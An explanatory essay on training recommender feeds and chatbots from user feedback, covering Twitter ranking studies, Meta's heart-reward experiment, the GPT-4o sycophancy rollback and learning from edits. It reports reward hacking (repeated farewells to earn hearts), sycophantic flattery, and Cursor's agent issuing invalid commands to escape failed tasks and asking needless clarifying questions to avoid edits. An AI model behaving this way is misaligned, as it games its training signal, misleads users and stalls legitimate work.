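In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether a real feed shows this kind of gap. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

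Overall, readers rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 SD. They also judged those political tweets to be much angrier, by 0.75 SD. Twitter's internal experiments had already found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm's timeline, so judging the two timelines by time spent would favour the one whose political tweets readers valued less.

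The differences in stated preference are small, and the overall result gives little support to the idea that engagement-based ranking fills feeds with things people don't want. The problem seems concentrated in politics. The algorithm's tweets left readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that follows stated preferences by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten that person most wanted. Compared with the algorithm's timeline, this feed had less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political sides. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed that follows stated preferences will give users a political echo chamber if they say they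 want one. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without partisan attacks greatly reduced hostility and avoided showing people more from their own side, but it added a goal that users hadn't asked for.

The simulation chose from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so few may have been civil posts from the other side. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and judging twenty tweets in a row may have tired them.

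People may also say they want what sounds respectable. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 young adults who wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. To reduce the pressure to look good, the researchers asked participants to design a feed for an invented person instead of themselves. They screened out people whose behaviour matched their stated wishes, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

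### Which ratings are missing

Milli and colleagues paid people for their answers, but a platform usually has to rely on the judgements its users volunteer. Suppose 1,000 people watch a film. If 200 love it and would give it five stars, while 800 find it mediocre and would give it three, the true average is 3.4. If 20% of the enthusiasts leave a rating but only 5% of the others do, the site receives 40 ratings of each kind and displays an average of 4.0.

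Inverse propensity weighting could correct this too, since dividing 40 by 0.20 and 40 by 0.05 gives back the 200 and the 800. Joachims and colleagues point out that self-selected star ratings are in one respect easier to handle than clicks, because a site knows which items each person rated. But the site also needs to know how the chance of rating depends on opinion. To learn that, a film site would have to survey viewers who didn't rate, whereas a search engine can measure position bias by swapping two results.

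Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, attribute much of the lack of explicit feedback to the effort it takes. Few people give it, those who do tend to be more expressive than average, and people are more willing to give it on entertainment than in complex tasks. Kim and colleagues note that asking everyone about everything would overwhelm users, and that answers about particular posts are hard to generalise to others. Buttons such as "not interested" could provide some of the missing feedback, but people rarely press them, partly because they can't see whether it changes anything.

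The missing ratings matter because clicks convey dislike poorly. Systems usually treat a click as a sign of interest, but the absence of a click may mean that the user rejected an item or never noticed it. In interviews with 34 people who used apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, Li and colleagues found that many clicked or skipped posts on purpose to get around this and steer their feeds. They give the example of a user who swipes quickly past videos she normally enjoys because she wants more variety. An algorithm that treats the skip as dislike would be wrong about those videos, though it might still give her more variety.

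### Feeds that take instructions

Language models have made it practical to let people state preferences in their own words. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add such statements to the weighted sum that recommender systems already use:

score = engagement score + w × (how well the item fits the user's request).

The weight w sets how much the request counts relative to past behaviour. Using a language model to compare every request with every item would be far too slow, so Carroll and colleagues used one to judge a large sample in advance and trained a smaller model to reproduce its judgements. In a study, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd reported more control and satisfaction than with traditional controls, and their engagement didn't fall.

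*Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes RecBot, which has had a much larger trial. RecBot lets shoppers type commands in everyday language into a shopping app's homepage feed, for example to rule out floral dresses or set a budget. One language-model agent turns each command into a list of things to include and avoid, and another adjusts the products' scores. About 57% of commands were negative, and clicks rarely provide that kind of information. Human evaluators judged that the next feed met the user's request 88.9% of the time.

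In a three-month test against the existing system, negative feedback fell by 0.71%, the variety of product categories people clicked on rose by 1.44%, and the value of sales rose by 1.40%. These changes are small, and Tang and colleagues report them without margins of error. Some of the fall in negative feedback could come from shoppers typing a complaint where they would previously have pressed a button. Still, the results suggest that a shop can let customers overrule its guesses without losing sales. The people who had previously complained most benefited least, and their negative feedback rose by 1.6%.

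Shopping is a favourable case because people often know what they want and the shop profits when they find it. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) applies a similar approach to YouTube Shorts, where it is harder to resist the next video. Its browser extension lets people list what they want to see more of and what to avoid. While they scroll, it shows them short questions to refine the list. It also plays and likes suitable videos in a background tab to influence YouTube's algorithm, and inserts or removes videos itself when that isn't enough.

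For ten days, eight people used Compass and seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to change their list or realign the feed. In the Compass group, 49.3% of the feed matched what people had asked to see, compared with 20.3% in the other group. Matching videos took up 58.7% of watch time in the Compass group and 21.0% in the other. Some of the difference is by design, because Compass keeps adding matching videos. But in both groups, the share of watch time spent on matching videos closely followed their share of the feed. People mostly watched what the feed offered, which is another reason not to treat watch time as a free choice.

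The questions during scrolling got people to say much more. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times each on average, while the other seven people made one refinement between them, and one forgot that the tool existed. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw or in whether they felt their time was well spent, and Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive because the groups were so small. Participants mostly asked for topics, such as Beatles history or New York restaurants. They seldom mentioned compulsive use, so even a feed that followed their instructions perfectly could have been just as hard to put down.

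## What happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' reactions?

Video feeds use people's reactions to choose among existing items. Chatbot developers can use reactions to change what the system writes. Meta and OpenAI both did this in products with very large audiences, and both published accounts of what went wrong.

### Rewarding hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the Meta AI assistant to attract heart emojis. Users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention, defined as a new user still being active in the second week. When the share of replies a user gave hearts to on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

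They then trained a reward model on a million replies, each labeled 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. A single label is harder to interpret than a choice between two replies to the same prompt, because a heart may reflect something earlier in the conversation. Training on single labels seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In a side experiment on public preference data, a reward model trained this way was 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than one trained on pairs.

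The final step combined this reward model with one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3). Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts. Han and colleagues trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight on hearts, randomly assigned live users to them, and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
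| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to about 1,100 and 1,280. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Replies became more cheerful but hardly changed in length.

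Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness score comes from a Bradley–Terry reward model and has an arbitrary zero point. The differences in score are more informative. If the aggressive chatbot's replies scored 0.25 lower than the baseline's on every prompt, the model would predict that annotators prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. For the moderate chatbot, the figure would be 52%.

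The rise in "bye" is an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured reward without doing what its designers wanted to reward. Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both heart-trained chatbots asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues classed only the aggressive chatbot as visibly hacking its reward, but in one of their samples the moderate chatbot answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been.

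### A good predictor of the wrong thing

Before using the reward model for training, Han and colleagues checked it against ten earlier chatbots. They averaged its scores for each chatbot's replies to the same 10,000 prompts and compared the averages with changes in how often live users reacted with a heart. The correlation was 0.95, and they concluded that the score could help decide which models to release.

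The developers hadn't trained any of those ten chatbots directly on hearts, so the correlation alone couldn't show what would happen once they did. The predictions held up fairly well. The average predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% for the moderate chatbot and 33% for the aggressive one, and live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. But hearts were a flawed target, since even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would have favoured farewells, which do get hearts. The actual reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

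Meta would need evidence other than hearts to show that hearts measure benefit. The correlation between hearts and retention is some evidence, but people who already like the chatbot probably give more hearts and also come back more often. If so, a chatbot that attracts more hearts wouldn't necessarily bring more people back. The researchers controlled for a few differences between users, such as how many prompts each user sent on the first day, but the published results of the live test cover only hearts, not retention.

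The smaller of the two increases, 9.7%, is also statistically fragile. Its p-value is 0.034, but the significance test treats every prompt as an independent trial, although users send several and some probably give hearts much more freely than others. If this dependence raised the variance by about 17%, the increase would no longer be significant at the 5% level. Five prompts per user, with a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, would be enough to cause that. The 28% increase would stay significant unless the variance rose nearly ninefold.

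Users give a heart by pressing and holding a message and picking an emoji. This is a deliberate act, although Han and colleagues call hearts implicit feedback, so hearts have the same self-selection problem as star ratings. The training data counts a reply without a heart as a negative example, even if the user never reacts to anything.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

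The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. The company believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs reward, so this reward is a plausible contributor but hasn't been shown to be the sole cause.

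Before launch, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI launched the model on the strength of the good results and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A chatbot trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test whether or not it has become more useful, so the favourable result was weaker evidence than it seemed.

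In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is difficult because, as Han and colleagues warn, retention may have little to do with any particular reply, which makes it much harder to model than hearts.

### Users or annotators

The case for user feedback is that users judge answers to their own questions, while annotators judge answers to other people's, following guidelines that researchers wrote. Someone who asks for help with a wedding speech knows whether the draft sounds right for the couple, while an annotator has to guess. Users also cover far more situations than any company could pay annotators to judge.

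But people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, which makes them poor judges of whether the answer is true. The timing of their reactions causes problems too. In *CharacterFlywheel*, which covers 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict users' reactions and concluded that the predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. They also gave thumbs-up at the end of conversations, around the time they said thank you or good night, much as Meta AI's users did with hearts. Nie and colleagues made annotators' preferences the main reward and used predicted reactions only to help select training examples.

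Using annotators' preferences didn't prevent overfitting. The reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, well above the usual range, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. In the live test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. Successful versions raised it by up to 19.4%, but since the stated goal was engagement, that doesn't show that users were better off.

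### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to limit how strongly training optimizes for the reward. Han and colleagues favoured the moderate weight, and after version 12 Nie and colleagues decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%. Such limits reduce the damage but don't change which responses earn a high reward, and at the moderate weight "bye" still became nearly three times as common.

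Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for future work that rewards predicted hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. In their experiment, the helpfulness model scored replies to a separate set of prompts, so it didn't score the replies that the heart model did. The new rule would reward a farewell when the user was leaving but not in answer to a greeting, provided the helpfulness model could distinguish the two cases. It would still reward flattery that both users and annotators like.

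Slingshot AI uses a similar order of priorities for Ash, its mental-health chatbot. According to *SAGE* (2026), the company tests up to three clinically reviewed sets of instructions at a time, excludes any that do worse on safety or sycophancy checks, and uses next-day retention as its main measure. *SAGE* defends this measure by noting that Ash users who engage more also improve more on a depression questionnaire. But people who are getting better may find it easier to keep using Ash, and someone who has become dependent on it would also return the next day.

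OpenAI now says that it will block a launch over qualitative concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. This policy would have given the testers' unease more weight in April 2025. But someone still has to notice the problem and describe it specifically enough to outweigh good A/B results, so the sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised at the same time may matter more.

### How users can steer

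These remedies all leave control with the developer. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks what users can do when a system simply maximises engagement. In Shirali's model, as in the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, the user's reflective side decides whether to engage and the impulsive side decides for how long.

Suppose a woman wants calm music while she works. She also loves a singer whose songs distract her, and she listens to them for twice as long as to calm music. Calm music is worth 10 to her each time, and the singer is worth 8. Most other listeners want the singer, so the service recommends the singer by default. To change this, she has to refuse the singer once, which means she gives up 8 now and gains 2 on every later recommendation.

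Whether this is worthwhile depends on how far ahead she looks. If she values each recommendation at a fraction γ of the one before, her effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), and refusing pays only if

1/(1 − γ) > 10/(10 − 8) = 5.

With a shorter horizon she accepts the singer every time, and the service has no reason to change.

If the service adds a "not for me" button that takes 1 unit of effort to press, she can press it and still accept the singer just under half the time. (If she accepted more often than that, the singer would bring the service more listening time than calm music would.) The first step is then worth about ½ × 8 − 1 = 3 to her instead of 0, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps because it lets her send a message without giving up all the music, and one that took less effort would help even more.

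The game assumes that users know what is good for them and that the system interprets their actions correctly. Real users rarely press feedback buttons. Meta AI users had little reason to give hearts strategically, since each heart became a training example for a shared model and didn't steer the user's own conversation.

### Learning from edits and conversations

An edit contains more information than a heart reaction because it shows what the answer should have been. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used edits to improve a tool that suggests code to programmers at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. The system records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer moves on, and treats the code that is now between those two parts as the right answer. Another language model trims this to the length of one suggestion, and the tool trains on the result.

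Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the tool also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which matters because a tool can raise its acceptance rate by making only safe suggestions. These figures show a trend, not a randomised comparison, and the team changed its methods throughout. Dong and colleagues also note that a programmer's final code may be a quick workaround.

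*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares two ways to train a model on user edits, in experiments with simulated users. One trains the model to imitate the edited text. The other treats the edited text as preferred and the original as rejected, which produces the kind of pair that DPO needs.

Either approach can go wrong if the editor knew something that the model didn't. A doctor might add a test result that arrived after the model drafted a note, and a model trained on the edited note could learn to invent test results. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, estimate that over 45% of edited notes from one medical product contain at least one change that the model's inputs don't support. Because real edits are private, the researchers simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries and trained three small models on them. Training on the raw edits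 brought the summaries closer to what clinicians had written but made all three models less faithful to the patient's records. One model's score on a five-point accuracy scale fell from 3.39 to 1.94. After the researchers filtered out unsupported edits, the models kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of faithfulness.

Ordinary conversation contains corrections too. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. Their method shows the model this complaint and recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer. The training signal for a token is

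log(probability with the complaint / probability without it).

If a user's complaint cuts a superfluous word's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal is −2.3, and training makes that word less likely next time without anyone having to rate anything. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised one 8-billion-parameter model's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.3% to 51.9% and improved its results on the other benchmarks. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding prompts. These benchmarks don't test what happens when a user wrongly objects to a correct answer, in which case the same formula could train the model to give in.

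Cursor, which makes a code editor, has the fastest retraining cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes retraining the company's coding agent on users' responses as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed when real users are trying to get things done. This is plausible for code, which often fails visibly, but less so for flattery, which users may enjoy.

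Even in coding, Cursor's agent learned to exploit loopholes in its training. Cursor discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. The company fixed this by counting those examples as failures. The agent also learned to ask unnecessary clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this when the agent's rate of editing fell, and changed the reward. Meta's chatbots trained on heart reactions had the opposite fault and asked too few questions.
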